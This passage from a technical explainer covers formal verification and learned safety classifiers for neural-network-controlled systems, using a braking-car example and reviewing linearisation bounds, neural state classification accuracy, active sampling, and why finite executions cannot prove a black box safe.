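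The networks in the pendulum experiment were very small; one had four layers of two neurons each. Sadraddini and colleagues had also trained a larger network by reinforcement learning, but it was too big for their algorithm to verify. They used it to train decision trees, which imitate its behaviour with yes-or-no tests and have only one affine cell per leaf. The trees performed better than the small networks.

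The limit is a worst case, and most patterns of active neurons never occur. Sun and colleagues found only 11 feasible patterns for a 32-neuron network in one region of the workspace, out of more than 4 billion conceivable ones. To take advantage of this, they work out in advance which combinations are impossible in each region. Adding neurons therefore does not always increase the work proportionally, but neither method guarantees that the number of cells stays manageable.

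### Grip times brake command

The car's dynamics were affine only because its grip was fixed. To classify starting states over the full range of roads, the analyst has to treat the grip *m* as a variable. The deceleration, 9.81·*m*·*u*, then contains a product of two variables. Linear constraints cannot express this product exactly, even if it is split into any finite number of affine pieces.

In *Verisig*, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that solvers for linear constraints can handle special cases such as discrete-time linear systems, but not typical nonlinear plants. They used networks with smooth *sigmoid* neurons, whose S-shaped response satisfies a simple differential equation, so they could rewrite the network in the same form as the plant and pass both to a tool for nonlinear differential equations.

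Another option is to replace the product with its best linear approximation near a typical point, which engineers call *linearisation*. At a grip of 0.6 and a brake command of 0.5, this gives

*m*·*u* ≈ 0.5·*m* + 0.6·*u* − 0.3.

The formula is exact at that point and accurate nearby. But if the car brakes fully on the most slippery road, *m* = 0.3 and *u* = 1. The linear model gives 0.15 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.45, while the true product is 0.30.

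From 20 m/s, a value of 0.45 means a stopping distance of 20²/(2·9.81·0.45), or about 45 metres. The obstacle is 60 metres away, so an exact verifier using the linear model would prove this start safe if the controller brakes fully. The real car needs 68 metres and hits the obstacle at almost 7 m/s, so the verdict is a missed danger even though the proof is correct for the linear model.

The true product minus the linear value is always (*m* − 0.6)·(*u* − 0.5). The model therefore overestimates the braking when the grip is below 0.6 and the brake command is above 0.5, as in hard braking on a slippery road, the situation that matters most for safety. In hard braking on a dry road, it underestimates the braking, which can produce false alarms. At full braking with a grip of 0.9, for example, it gives 0.75 instead of 0.90. Like a trained classifier, the linearised model can err in both directions.

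Engineers can sometimes remove the nonlinearity by changing the control loop. Sun and colleagues allow nonlinear robots if an inner control law or a change of variables makes the motion exactly linear. For the car, the network could output a desired deceleration, and an inner loop could divide it by 9.81·*m* to get the brake command. But the inner loop would need the exact value of the grip, and a proof for the redesigned car would not apply to the original one.

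### Adding a bound on the error

A linear model becomes safe to use if the analyst adds a guaranteed bound on its error. Over the car's full range of grips and brake commands, (*m* − 0.6)·(*u* − 0.5) stays between −0.15 and 0.15, so the true product is always within 0.15 of the linear value. For full braking at a grip of 0.3, this bound puts the product between 0.30 and 0.60. The stopping distance from 20 m/s is then between 34 and 68 metres, so the verifier can no longer prove this start safe.

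It also fails to prove safety in some cases that are safe. At a grip of 0.36, full braking stops the car in 57 metres, but the lower bound on the product is 0.33, which corresponds to 62 metres. The verdict is therefore "unknown" even though the car stops in time. If the analyst halves the ranges of grips and commands and linearises each part separately, the maximum error falls from 0.15 to less than 0.04.

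The bounds can also follow the shape of the product more closely. Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, use a standard set of four inequalities known as the McCormick envelope. With *m* between 0.3 and 0.9 and *u* between 0 and 1, they are

*m*·*u* ≥ 0.3·*u*, *m*·*u* ≥ 0.9·*u* + *m* − 0.9, *m*·*u* ≤ 0.9·*u*, *m*·*u* ≤ 0.3·*u* + *m* − 0.3.

At full braking, the upper and lower bounds both equal *m*, so there is no error and the start at a grip of 0.36 passes. The bounds are loosest in the middle of the range, where they are 0.15 from the true value.

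*OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021), the earlier method on which this work builds, instead rewrites a product as the exponential of a sum of logarithms and encloses the exponential and logarithm curves between straight-line segments. With either method, the closed loop again becomes a mixed-integer linear program, but the program now over-approximates the plant.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, bounded the network and the plant separately. Their plant was an underpowered car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and its equations contain a cosine. They divided the state space into 341,523 cells, and in each cell they bounded the cosine and worked out which actions the network could choose. From these bounds they proved that the car reaches the top from every starting state.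 They also tried finding the possible actions with 100 random samples instead of a verifier. The samples missed an action in one cell, so a proof based on them would not have covered everything the network could do.

The error bound can be hard to prove. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) linearised the controller instead of the plant. They studied an aircraft that uses camera images to steer along a taxiway, with a controller that acts continuously rather than at fixed intervals. In each of 16,384 cells, they fitted a linear model to the network's outputs and added a margin based on how much the model differed from those outputs. CORA then handled the plant's nonlinear equations.

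If every margin is large enough, the aircraft provably stays on the runway from 84% of the state space. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues checked the margins with two leading network verifiers, but for about 80% of the cells the verifiers neither proved the margin nor found a violation. Most of the other cells passed, while a few had errors about 5% larger than the margin. Widening all the margins by 10% reduced the safe share to 83%. The result is still conditional because the original margins remain unproven for most cells, even though the researchers knew all the network's weights.

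### Replacing the plant with a fitted network

A third approach is to train a second ReLU network to approximate the plant's dynamics. The controller and the fitted plant are then both piecewise affine, so the exact methods work again. Akintunde and colleagues (2018) did this for the pendulum, whose equations contain a sine. They note that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

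Training may fail to find a close approximation even if one exists, and the analyst also has to measure how close the fitted network is. The definition used by Akintunde and colleagues allows any error measure, including the average error on a representative sample, but an average can hide the errors that affect the safety verdict. Suppose the fitted plant for the braking car were the linear formula 0.5·*m* + 0.6·*u* − 0.3. Over the whole range of grips and brake commands, its average absolute error is less than 0.04, and its overestimates and underestimates cancel out completely. Verification using this formula would still prove that the car stops safely on a slippery road when it actually crashes.

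Errors also add up over time. In that crash, the fitted plant overestimates the deceleration by about 1.5 metres per second squared. After one second the predicted position is off by 0.7 metres, and after four seconds it is off by 12 metres. Akintunde and colleagues acknowledge that longer runs need increasingly accurate approximations.

Ivanov and colleagues remark that it is unclear how the properties of the fitted system relate to those of the real plant. Sidrane and colleagues go further, stating that finding no counterexample for a data-driven model does not support a sound claim about the original system. A counterexample can be checked by running the real system from the state it identifies, but a safety proof covers only the fitted model. For the pendulum, Akintunde and colleagues found a state from which the controller pushes slightly in the wrong direction. They also proved that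 the mirror-image failure on the other side is impossible in the fitted pendulum.

If the analyst had a worst-case bound on the difference between the fitted network and the plant, they could add it to every step, as with linearisation error, and obtain a sound over-approximation.

### Why a black box offers neither bound

For the braking car, the error bound of 0.15 came from the formula for the product. If the plant is a black box, the analyst has no such formula. The analyst can test selected grips and brake commands and compare the results with a linear or fitted model, but this gives the error only at the tested points. The real brakes could match the model at all of those points and still be much weaker in a narrow band of grips between two tests. If the controller is also a black box, the analyst cannot work out its affine cells, so the polytopic-tree algorithm cannot expand an execution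 into a region.

To say anything certain about untested points, the analyst needs to know how quickly the plant's behaviour can change. A *Lipschitz constant* limits how much a function's output can change for a given change in its input. In the car's range, the product *m*·*u* changes by at most 1 per unit of grip and 0.9 per unit of brake command. If every combination is within 0.01 of a tested one in both grip and command, the product at any untested point differs from the nearest measurement by at most 0.019.

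*Data-driven reachability* methods, which compute reachable sets from measured runs instead of equations, have the same requirement. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier methods that enclose every linear model consistent with the data and a known limit on the noise. To extend these methods to nonlinear plants, the analyst has to supply a Lipschitz constant and the data's *covering radius*, the farthest a point can be from the nearest data point. The paper's own method needs neither, but its guarantee is probabilistic, so it applies to most new runs rather than all of them.

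The analyst can calculate the covering radius from the data, but not the Lipschitz constant. The steepest change between any two measurements gives only a lower bound on the constant. For the car, the limits of 1 and 0.9 came from the formula, which the analyst of a black box does not have.

Linearity is even stronger prior knowledge. If the analyst knows that, at a fixed grip, the speed lost in one second is proportional to the brake command, a single noise-free measurement determines the effect of every other command. But that measurement cannot show that the relationship is proportional.

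## How is a safety classifier trained on executions?

An analyst without a system's equations can still train a classifier on labelled executions. In *How to Learn a Model Checker*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks this way to predict whether a system reaches an unsafe state within a time bound. The system must be deterministic, and there must be a way to label any given state, but the dynamics can be a black box. A year later, largely the same team extended the method and named it *Neural State Classification*.

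### From runs to a tested classifier

For the braking car, the method has seven steps:

1. Choose a sampling distribution, such as the uniform distribution over the rectangle of speeds and grips.
2. Draw starting states from it, say 20,000 pairs (*v*, *m*).
3. Run the car from each one until it stops or crashes.
4. Label the state 1 if the car touched the obstacle and 0 if it did not. About 4,000 of the 20,000 states get a 1.
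5. Fit a classifier. If it is a neural network, training adjusts its weights until its output, a number between 0 and 1, is close to the labels on average.
6. Set a threshold, usually 0.5. The classifier calls a state unsafe if the output is at or above the threshold. A lower threshold means fewer missed dangers and more false alarms.
7. Draw fresh states, run the car from those too, and count how often the classifier is wrong.

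The example now has two networks, a controller that brakes the car and a classifier that predicts whether the controller will brake in time. Training the classifier takes only starting states and labels, so it would work the same way if a fixed formula operated the brakes instead of a network. In experiments by Phan and colleagues, a trained classifier took about a millisecond per state, which is fast enough for an onboard monitor.

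### Labelling the starting states

Phan and colleagues call a procedure that labels states an *oracle*. For deterministic systems, their oracle is a simulator that detects when a run enters the unsafe set. Their 2017 version checked the run only at discrete time steps, so a run that entered and left the unsafe set between two steps counted as safe. This can matter when the motion is fast. In the collision-avoidance example, the unsafe zone is at most 1,000 feet across, and two aircraft closing at 1,200 feet per second pass through it in less than a second.

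A nondeterministic system can behave in several ways from the same state, and the state is positive if any of them reaches the unsafe set. One safe run therefore does not show that the state is negative. For these systems, Phan and colleagues use dReal, a solver for logical formulas that contain nonlinear arithmetic. If dReal finds that no execution from the state can reach the unsafe set, this proves the state is negative. If it finds that one can, the result holds only up to a chosen numerical precision, so the oracle then uses dReal to try to rule out that the state is negative. Phan and colleagues planned to label a state positive if dReal could rule out neither label, but this never happened in their experiments.

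dReal needs the system's equations, so it cannot label the states of a black box. The simulator can, but its labels are only as good as its match with the real system. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) addresses this problem for an estimated safe region of a controlled system. The researchers simulated states along the region's boundary repeatedly, varying the model's parameters by 5%. They found no unsafe state inside the boundary, though they note that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

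The oracle can also be a person. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), an observer watches a robot and stops any run that becomes unsafe, so nobody has to define the unsafe set in advance. If the observer tends to step in early, the learned danger region is larger.

### Choosing which states to run

Phan and colleagues use three sampling methods:

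- *Uniform* sampling makes every state in the chosen range equally likely.
- *Balanced* sampling produces equal numbers of positive and negative states. It helps when danger is rare, because a uniform sample may then contain too few positive states to train on.
- *Dynamics-aware* sampling makes a state as likely as it would be in operation. The analyst simulates many random runs from the system's normal starting region and counts how often they visit each part of the state space.

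Balanced sampling gets its negative states from uniform draws. To get positive states, the analyst picks states inside the unsafe set and simulates the system backward in time, negating every rate of change and reversing every switch between modes. Any state on such a path is positive, because the system can run forward from it to the unsafe set within the time bound.

Running the system backward requires its equations. For the braking car, the analyst would start at the moment of a crash and undo the braking, which requires the formula for deceleration. If the network updates its command only once a second, the analyst also has to work out which earlier states would have led the network to issue that command. This form of balanced sampling is therefore not a black-box method, even though the classifier itself needs only labelled states.

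The 2017 version had a substitute that needs only runs. Whenever a uniform draw was positive, Phan and colleagues sampled more states in a small region around it. For a pendulum on a cart, 12.5% of a uniform sample was positive, compared with 40.8% of the larger training set built this way. However, this method adds samples only in danger regions that the uniform draws have already hit. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses another method that works for a black box. It keeps simulating until a set number of runs have ended in failure, so the total number of runs depends on how rare failure is. If failures were as rare as draws that land in the braking car's pocket, one failure would take about 12,000 runs on average.

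### Accuracy on six systems

Phan and colleagues tested Neural State Classification on six *hybrid systems*, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches between modes. The systems have between 2 and 29 variables and include a spiking nerve cell, a pendulum on a cart, a quadcopter, a cruise controller, a car's air-fuel control system (the "powertrain") and a helicopter. None of their descriptions includes a neural network controller. The pendulum follows a hand-written formula, and the nerve cell has no controller at all. The method applies equally to network-controlled systems, but these results do not show how accurate it would be on a controller that fails in irregular pockets of states.

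The standard design used 20,000 training states and 10,000 test states. The main classifier was a network with three hidden layers of ten sigmoid neurons each. For a system with two variables, such a network has only 261 adjustable numbers, and training took between 2 and 19 seconds. Phan and colleagues compared it with:

- a similar network of ReLU neurons;
- a *shallow* network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons;
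- a *support vector machine*, which computes a boundary from a weighted selection of the training states;
- a decision tree; and
- a *nearest-neighbour* rule, which copies the label of the closest training state.

The table gives the percentage of test states that each classifier labelled correctly, with uniform sampling for both training and testing.

| Classifier | Nerve cell | Pendulum | Quadcopter | Cruise control | Powertrain | Helicopter |
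|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network, sigmoid | 99.81 | 99.98 | 99.83 | 99.95 | 96.68 | 98.49 |
| Deep network, ReLU | 99.52 | 99.93 | 99.89 | 99.98 | 96.21 | 98.00 |
| Shallow network | 99.17 | 99.81 | 99.85 | 99.84 | 96.02 | 97.69 |
| Support vector machine | 98.73 | 99.84 | 97.33 | 99.88 | 92.26 | 95.58 |
| Decision tree | 99.30 | 99.60 | 99.52 | 99.84 | 95.59 | 80.07 |
| Nearest neighbour | 97.03 | 99.69 | 99.53 | 99.49 | 71.44 | 67.39 |

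On the four easier systems, copying the label of the nearest training state is already at least 97% accurate, so accuracy above 99% is less impressive than it sounds. The differences between methods are much clearer on the powertrain and the helicopter. The helicopter has 29 variables, and a grid with just two values for each would need more than 500 million states. With 20,000 training states, the nearest one is usually too far away for its label to be a reliable prediction.

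On the two hard systems, training on a million states instead of 20,000 cut the total error by a factor of about 19 for the helicopter and between 4 and 5 for the powertrain. Accuracy rose from 98.49% to 99.92% on the helicopter and from 96.68% to 99.25% on the powertrain. Missed dangers fell from 0.84% to 0.04% of all test states on the helicopter and from 1.28% to 0.33% on the powertrain.

Phan and colleagues report 99.25% to 99.98% accuracy for the best classifier on each system. The lower figure is for the powertrain system, with a million training states. With 20,000 training states, no classifier exceeded 97.2% on that system. They also ran hypothesis tests on the error rates and tried two ways of reducing the number of dangerous states the classifiers missed.

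Unknown parameters make the task harder. Phan and colleagues treated constants of the nerve-cell model as extra inputs, each varying by up to 50% in either direction. Accuracy was at least 99.7% with one or two parameters and about 98% with three to five. Every case used 110,000 training states, although each added parameter enlarged the space they had to cover.

A classifier's accuracy figure applies only to the distribution of its test states. Phan and colleagues retrained the sigmoid network on a sample that was half uniform and half dynamics-aware, then tested it on states that the system would visit in operation. Accuracy on the powertrain rose from 96.68% to 100%, probably because the system rarely visits the difficult states, but accuracy on the cruise controller fell from 99.95% to 99.14%.

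In the 2017 experiments, Phan and colleagues also found that the errors were mostly along the border between positive and negative states. They divided the state spaces of the pendulum and the nerve cell into 400 regions each and tested 10,000 states in every region. The network made no errors in most regions, but its accuracy may have been as low as about 96% in the worst ones. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy near the border.

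### What universal approximation promises

Phan and colleagues justify the use of neural networks with a 1989 theorem by Hornik, Stinchcombe and White. By this theorem, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any *Borel-measurable* function as closely as desired, given enough neurons. Practically every function that arises in engineering is Borel-measurable. Phan and colleagues prove that the true classifier *F\** is too, under mild assumptions: the state space is bounded, only rational points in time count, and states that a computer cannot tell apart share a label.

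The theorem guarantees a match "as closely as desired" on all but a small share of the states, and that share could contain a small dangerous region. *F\** jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the danger region, while the output of a sigmoid network changes continuously, so there are always states near the edge where the output is off by about a half or more, however large the network is.

The theorem also guarantees only that suitable weights exist, without specifying how many neurons they require. Phan and colleagues chose the size of their networks by trial and error. A single hidden layer of five neurons was too small for the nerve cell and the pendulum, while larger networks tended to overfit, matching the training states at the expense of others. As with a network fitted to the plant, training may not find suitable weights even if they exist. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that very high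 precision might be out of reach, since it would require very large training sets, many neurons and a precise learning algorithm.

Even a perfect training algorithm might not find *F\**, because it minimises the average error on the training states, and many different functions can do this equally well. A uniform sample of 20,000 starts for the braking car contains one or two states from the pocket on average. Getting two of them completely wrong adds only 0.0001 to the mean squared error. A network with the right weights could mark the pocket as dangerous, but finding those weights would barely reduce the training error.

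### Choosing the next run from the results so far

A uniform sample spends most of its runs far from the border, where the outcome is easy to predict. If each run is an expensive simulation, it makes sense to choose the next one in light of the earlier results. This is called *active sampling*, and Quindlen and colleagues combine it with a support vector machine. Their classifier computes

*H*(*x*) = Σ *αⱼ*·*yⱼ*·exp(−‖*xⱼ* − *x*‖²/*γ*²).

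The *xⱼ* are selected training states, called support vectors. The label *yⱼ* is +1 for a safe state and −1 for an unsafe one, and the weight *αⱼ* is positive, so each support vector shifts *H*(*x*) toward its own label. This effect shrinks with distance from *x*, at a rate set by *γ*. The classifier labels *x* safe if *H*(*x*) is positive and unsafe if it is negative.

Quindlen and colleagues choose the run they expect to change the classifier most. Under the training objective, a run from *x* with label *y* would push the classifier to change with a strength of 1 − *y*·*H*(*x*). The analyst does not know *y* before the run, so the method substitutes the current prediction, the sign of *H*(*x*). The expected strength is then 1 − |*H*(*x*)|, so the method picks the untested state where *H*(*x*) is closest to zero, which is the state nearest the classifier's current boundary as measured by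 *H*. The analyst runs the system from there, adds the label to the training set, retrains and repeats. To save time, the method can pick a batch of states between retrainings, with a penalty for states that are too similar.

This substitution makes the rule pass over the most informative states, because it treats every prediction as correct. If the prediction at *x* is wrong, the true push is 1 + |*H*(*x*)|, so the most informative run would reveal a danger deep inside a region that the classifier labels safe with high confidence. The rule does explore large empty areas, since *H* fades to zero far from all the support vectors, but it does not prioritize a pocket much smaller than *γ* that is surrounded by safe samples.

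In the case studies of Quindlen and colleagues, active sampling had a lower average error than random sampling with the same number of runs. The largest case study was an adaptive control system with four uncertain quantities and a grid of 1.285 million possible conditions. After 500 runs, active sampling misclassified an average of 5.17% of the grid, compared with 9.16% for random sampling.

Two smaller case studies allow a comparison with proof-based methods. For a standard nonlinear oscillator, a simple proof-based method wrongly labelled nearly 12% of the states unsafe, and both sampling methods had a lower total error. For an adaptive controller with two unknown parameters, the proof-based method rejected 35% of the safe conditions, while the learned classifier was wrong on 2.58% of all conditions. However, the proof-based method's errors were all false alarms, whereas about half of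 the classifier's errors (1.30% of all conditions) were unsafe conditions that it called safe. Quindlen and colleagues write that nobody can completely eliminate such errors and that a "safe" prediction from a learned classifier is weaker than a proof.

Active sampling also complicates testing. *Cross-validation*, a common way to estimate a classifier's error, repeatedly sets aside part of the training data as a test. On the oscillator, the cross-validation estimate rose as sampling went on, even though the true error was falling, because a growing share of the training states lay near the boundary, where mistakes are most likely. Quindlen and colleagues conclude that the analyst needs a separate, randomly drawn test set, but the extra runs reduce the savings from active sampling.

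### Using how close each run came to failure

A label of 0 or 1 does not record how close a run came to failure. A car that stops 40 metres short of the obstacle and one that stops 10 centimetres short are both safe, but the second run suggests that unsafe states are nearby. *Active Sampling for Closed-loop Statistical Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) records this margin for each run. It then fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the margin at every untested state and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The uncertainty is smaller near tested states. The probability that a state is safe is calculated from its predicted margin and the uncertainty of that prediction.

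The next run starts from the state whose predicted probability of being safe is closest to one half. Suppose the model predicts that the car will stop 5 metres short from one start, with a standard deviation of 5 metres, and 10 metres short from another, with a standard deviation of 20 metres. The first start is then safe with a probability of 84% and the second with 69%, so the next run uses the second. The earlier rule would have used the first because its predicted margin is closer to zero.

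Quindlen and colleagues tested this on a simulated aircraft autopilot that must hold its altitude within 35 feet during a turn. After 500 runs, the average error was below 3%, 37% lower than with the next-best method and up to 50% lower than with the other two. Predictions that the model rated more than 95% certain were wrong much less often. These ratings depend on assumptions about how smoothly the margin varies. When the researchers fixed the model's smoothness settings in another test instead of re-estimating them from the data, the error could increase as they added runs.

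### Successors and current results

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) also uses a Gaussian process, but it uses three rules to choose runs. The first selects states whose outcomes are uncertain and that are likely to occur in operation, the second refines the known boundaries of failure regions, and the third samples where failure is likely. The first rule makes the search depend less on boundaries found by earlier runs.

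If the equations are available, the analyst can directly choose training states near the boundary. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) uses a classical result from optimal control to compute paths that barely stay safe, then adds states along those paths to the training data. Neither this method nor balanced sampling is possible for a black box.

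The approach of Phan and colleagues developed into *Neural Predictive Monitoring*, which predicts violations while a system runs. In *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023) extend it to random systems and to systems whose state is only partly visible. The method works for any black box that has a labelling oracle, but they describe the result as "inherently approximate", so they add *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out examples to measure how far to trust each prediction. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) continues this work using generative models of complex random systems. The flight-testing monitor uses conformal prediction to set its alert threshold. Its classifier applies a nearest-neighbour rule, the weakest method in the 2018 comparison, to a forecast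 of the aircraft's state.

Testing has also become more careful. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* takes roughly half of its test states from the region that the classifier labels safe and the rest from outside it, so the "safe" verdicts are tested thoroughly even when that region is small. The paper reports both how often unsafe states are labeled safe and how often safe states are labeled unsafe, because a classifier that labels every state unsafe would never make the first error.

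None of this has removed the basic limitation. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a November 2026 survey, states that learned safety certificates carry no guarantee by themselves because of the networks' approximation errors. The remaining errors can be rare, as a recent experiment shows. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) trains networks to identify the starting states from which a system settles into a desired motion without leaving a permitted region. During selection, the researchers retested the best candidates on 500,000 fresh samples. They also simulated about 1.6 million states inside the estimated regions across three test cases. In each case, exactly one state left the permitted region, and a more precise simulation confirmed all three failures.

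## Why can finitely many executions not settle the question?

Training a classifier on more executions makes its errors rarer, but no finite number of safe executions can prove that a black-box system is safe. The proof applies to every method that learns only from executions, whatever classifier or sampling rule it uses.

### Two cars with the same executions

Suppose an analyst runs the braking car from finitely many starting states, and it stops in time in every run. The runs used finitely many values of the grip *m*. Some value *m*\* therefore lies between two tested ones, and for a small enough *w*, no run used a grip within *w* of *m*\*. Now take a second car that differs from the first only in its brake command:

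*u*′ = max(0, *u* − *b*), where *b* = max(0, 1 − |*m* − *m*\*|/*w*).

At every tested grip, *b* is 0, so the two cars brake identically and all their executions match. At *m*\*, *b* is 1 and the second car never brakes. Even at the lowest starting speed, it hits the obstacle after six seconds. With four more ReLU neurons, the original network can compute *u*′ exactly, so the second car is also an ordinary neural-network-controlled system.

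A method that uses only the executions receives the same data from both cars, so it gives both the same verdict. If the verdict is "safe", it is wrong about the second car. If it is anything else, the method has failed to certify the first car, which may be safe. A sound method therefore can't certify either car.

Choosing each run based on earlier results does not help. We can let the method finish its runs on the first car, then design the second car to behave differently only near a grip that the method never tried. The method would get the same results on the second car, so it would choose the same runs. If the method makes random choices, we can make its chance of testing an affected grip as low as we like by making *w* small enough.

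The argument requires more starting states than the analyst can run. If the car had only a few thousand, running them all would settle the question. Speeds and grips stored as 32-bit numbers form about 180 trillion pairs, a finite number but too many to run. Bak and Tran made the number manageable for the aircraft system by rounding the state before it reaches the networks. They could then run the networks on every relevant rounded state and use the equations of flight for the rest of the analysis. For cases where the aircraft carrying the system flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof does not cover the original system, which does no rounding.

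*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related theorem about predicting where a robot will go. The analyst has an approximate model of the robot, a few measured one-step movements of the real one, and a fixed sequence of control inputs to check. Suppose the planned path crosses a region with no measurements. Two possible robots can then fit all the data, yet one ends up a distance *a* to the left of the prediction and the other *a* to the right. A set guaranteed to contain the next state has to include both positions, so it must be at least 2*a* wide. Since the data place no limit on *a*, a sound method must either give no answer or return a set of unlimited width. The theorem covers fixed control sequences rather than closed loops, but it relies on the same kind of change between data points.

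Extra data from one region can make predictions worse elsewhere. In a simulated vehicle, Huang and colleagues tested a method that estimates one error bound from all the measurements, which came from a single corridor, and applies it everywhere. As the number of measurements rose from 25 to 400, the predicted sets became narrower and fully contained only 4.5% of the paths outside the corridor, down from 42%.

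### One failure is enough

A single execution that reaches the unsafe set proves that the system is unsafe, but even a million safe executions support only a statistical claim, such as a bound on how common unsafe executions are.

The refutation assumes that the simulator is faithful. If the simulated brakes are too weak, the car can crash in simulation where the real one would stop. The simulator can also miss real crashes if the brakes are too strong. Methods that search for counterexamples on a learned model therefore have to check them on the actual system. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) fits a model to recorded runs and computes an input that should violate the requirement. The method reports a counterexample only if the actual system violates the requirement on that input.

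### How often random samples miss the pocket

A uniform draw falls in the braking car's region of avoidable crashes with probability *p* ≈ 0.000083. The probability that *N* independent draws all miss this region is (1 − *p*)ᴺ ≈ e^(−*pN*).

| Uniform draws | Average number of hits | Chance of no hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 43% |
| 20,000 | 1.7 | 19% |
| 30,000 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 55,000 | 4.6 | 1% |

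Phan and colleagues use 20,000 training states in their standard design, and 10,000 test states. The training set contains no state from the pocket about 20% of the time, and the test set contains none 43% of the time. About 8% of the time, neither set contains one, so the analyst has no evidence that the pocket exists.

For a 99% chance of at least one hit, the analyst needs about 4.6/*p* draws, which is about 55,000 here. If the pocket were a tenth as wide in both directions, the analyst would need about 5.5 million. The number would rise just as much if the crash also depended on a third variable, such as the car's load, and occurred in only 1% of that variable's range.

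An evenly spaced grid does better than random draws if the analyst knows how small a pocket can be. A grid with steps of 0.05 m/s in speed and 0.02 in grip has 12,000 points and is certain to hit this pocket. But the analyst cannot learn the smallest possible pocket size from the executions, and a slightly smaller pocket could fit between the grid points.

The aircraft system has dangerous states that are much rarer. Bak and Tran found collisions by working backward from the unsafe set, then measured how often random simulation would find any. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters, each as large as an earlier evaluation of the networks. A batch contained 17 collisions on average when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but 0.07 when the difference in altitude was changing, so about 93% of batches in the second case would contain none. At that rate, it takes roughly 100 million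 simulations to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one collision.

The collisions that random simulation found were also unrepresentative. In 150 million runs with changing altitude, no collision involved the controlled aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second. Backward analysis found a collision at 964 feet per second. An analyst who had only the random runs might have concluded that the danger was limited to slow aircraft.

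### Why a hit may not move the boundary

If one of the 20,000 training states does land in the pocket, the analyst has a counterexample, but the classifier trained on those states may still label the whole pocket safe.

Even a rule that reproduces every training label would identify only part of the pocket. If we measure speed and grip as fractions of their ranges, neighbouring samples are typically about 0.7% apart. The pocket spans 3.3% of the grip range but only 0.25% of the speed range. A nearest-neighbour rule would therefore mark roughly a fifth of the pocket's length as dangerous, along with some safe states on either side.

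Most other classifiers don't have to reproduce every label. When a neural network is trained to minimise average error, fitting one isolated state barely lowers that error and would require a steep spike in the network's output. Support vector machines usually cap the weight of each training state, so many safe neighbours can outweigh a single dangerous one. This smoothing helps when labels are noisy, because an isolated label is then often wrong. In a deterministic system with an accurate simulator, the isolated label is correct, so smoothing removes accurate information.

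It is therefore worth checking the training labels before relying on the classifier. One positive training state in the strip below 18 m/s shows that the strip is unsafe, even if the classifier labels that state safe. A positive test state in the strip is also easy to overlook, because it may add only one error in 10,000 to the errors along the border of the large crash region.

### Searching for failures

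An analyst who needs only one failure can search for it directly instead of sampling uniformly. Most falsification tools measure how close each run came to the unsafe set and use this to choose the next starting state. ARCH-COMP has a separate category for falsification tools.

Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022), in *NExG*, steer the search with a trained network. It predicts how to shift the starting state so that the system's state at a later time moves in a chosen direction. The search works as follows:

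1. Run the system from a random start and choose a target inside the unsafe set.
2. Find the time at which the run comes closest to the target.
3. Use the network to predict a shift in the starting state that would move the run closer to the target at that time.
4. Run the system from the new start and repeat.

NExG needs only recorded runs, so it works on a black box. On one benchmark with four state variables and a neural network controller, the established tool S-TaLiRo used an average of 95 of its 100 permitted runs, and its best runs were on average still outside the unsafe set. NExG needed three runs on average and ended inside it. NExG's count excludes the 440 runs used to train its network, though that network can be reused for later searches on the same system.

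Goyal and colleagues prove that the search approaches its target if the network's predictions are accurate enough and neighbouring executions separate or converge at bounded rates. They warn that it can fail badly on chaotic systems. The braking car's pocket could be hard to find for a different reason. If the car stops comfortably short of the obstacle from every start just outside the pocket, nothing in those runs indicates that nearby starts lead to a crash.

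When a search fails, the runs alone also cannot show whether the target was unreachable or the search missed it. In one test, Goyal and colleagues chose 200 targets from a box drawn around the states that a system can reach, and NExG reached 137 of them. Many of the failed searches ended at the edge of the starting set, which suggests that their targets were unreachable.

Finding one failure does not show where the others are. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most extreme or most likely one. They are well suited to disproving safety but much less suited to mapping all the positive states.

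### What smoothness buys, and what it costs

The second car in the proof needs a controller whose brake command changes very abruptly. In 20,000 uniformly drawn grip values, the widest gap between neighbouring values is typically about 0.0003. To fit the change inside that gap, the command has to fall from 1 to 0 as the grip changes by 0.00015. If the analyst knew that the command could never change that steeply, they could rule out this particular second car.

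Smoothness can also extend the result of one run to nearby starting speeds. At 20 m/s and a grip of 0.7, each additional metre per second adds about 3 metres to the stopping distance under full braking. Suppose the analyst knows that, at this grip, the distance left when the car stops never changes by more than 10 metres for each 1 m/s change in starting speed. A run that ends with more than 10 metres left then proves that every starting speed within 1 m/s of that run's is safe. Four such runs, from 11, 13, 15 and 17 m/s, cover the whole range from 10 to 18 m/s.

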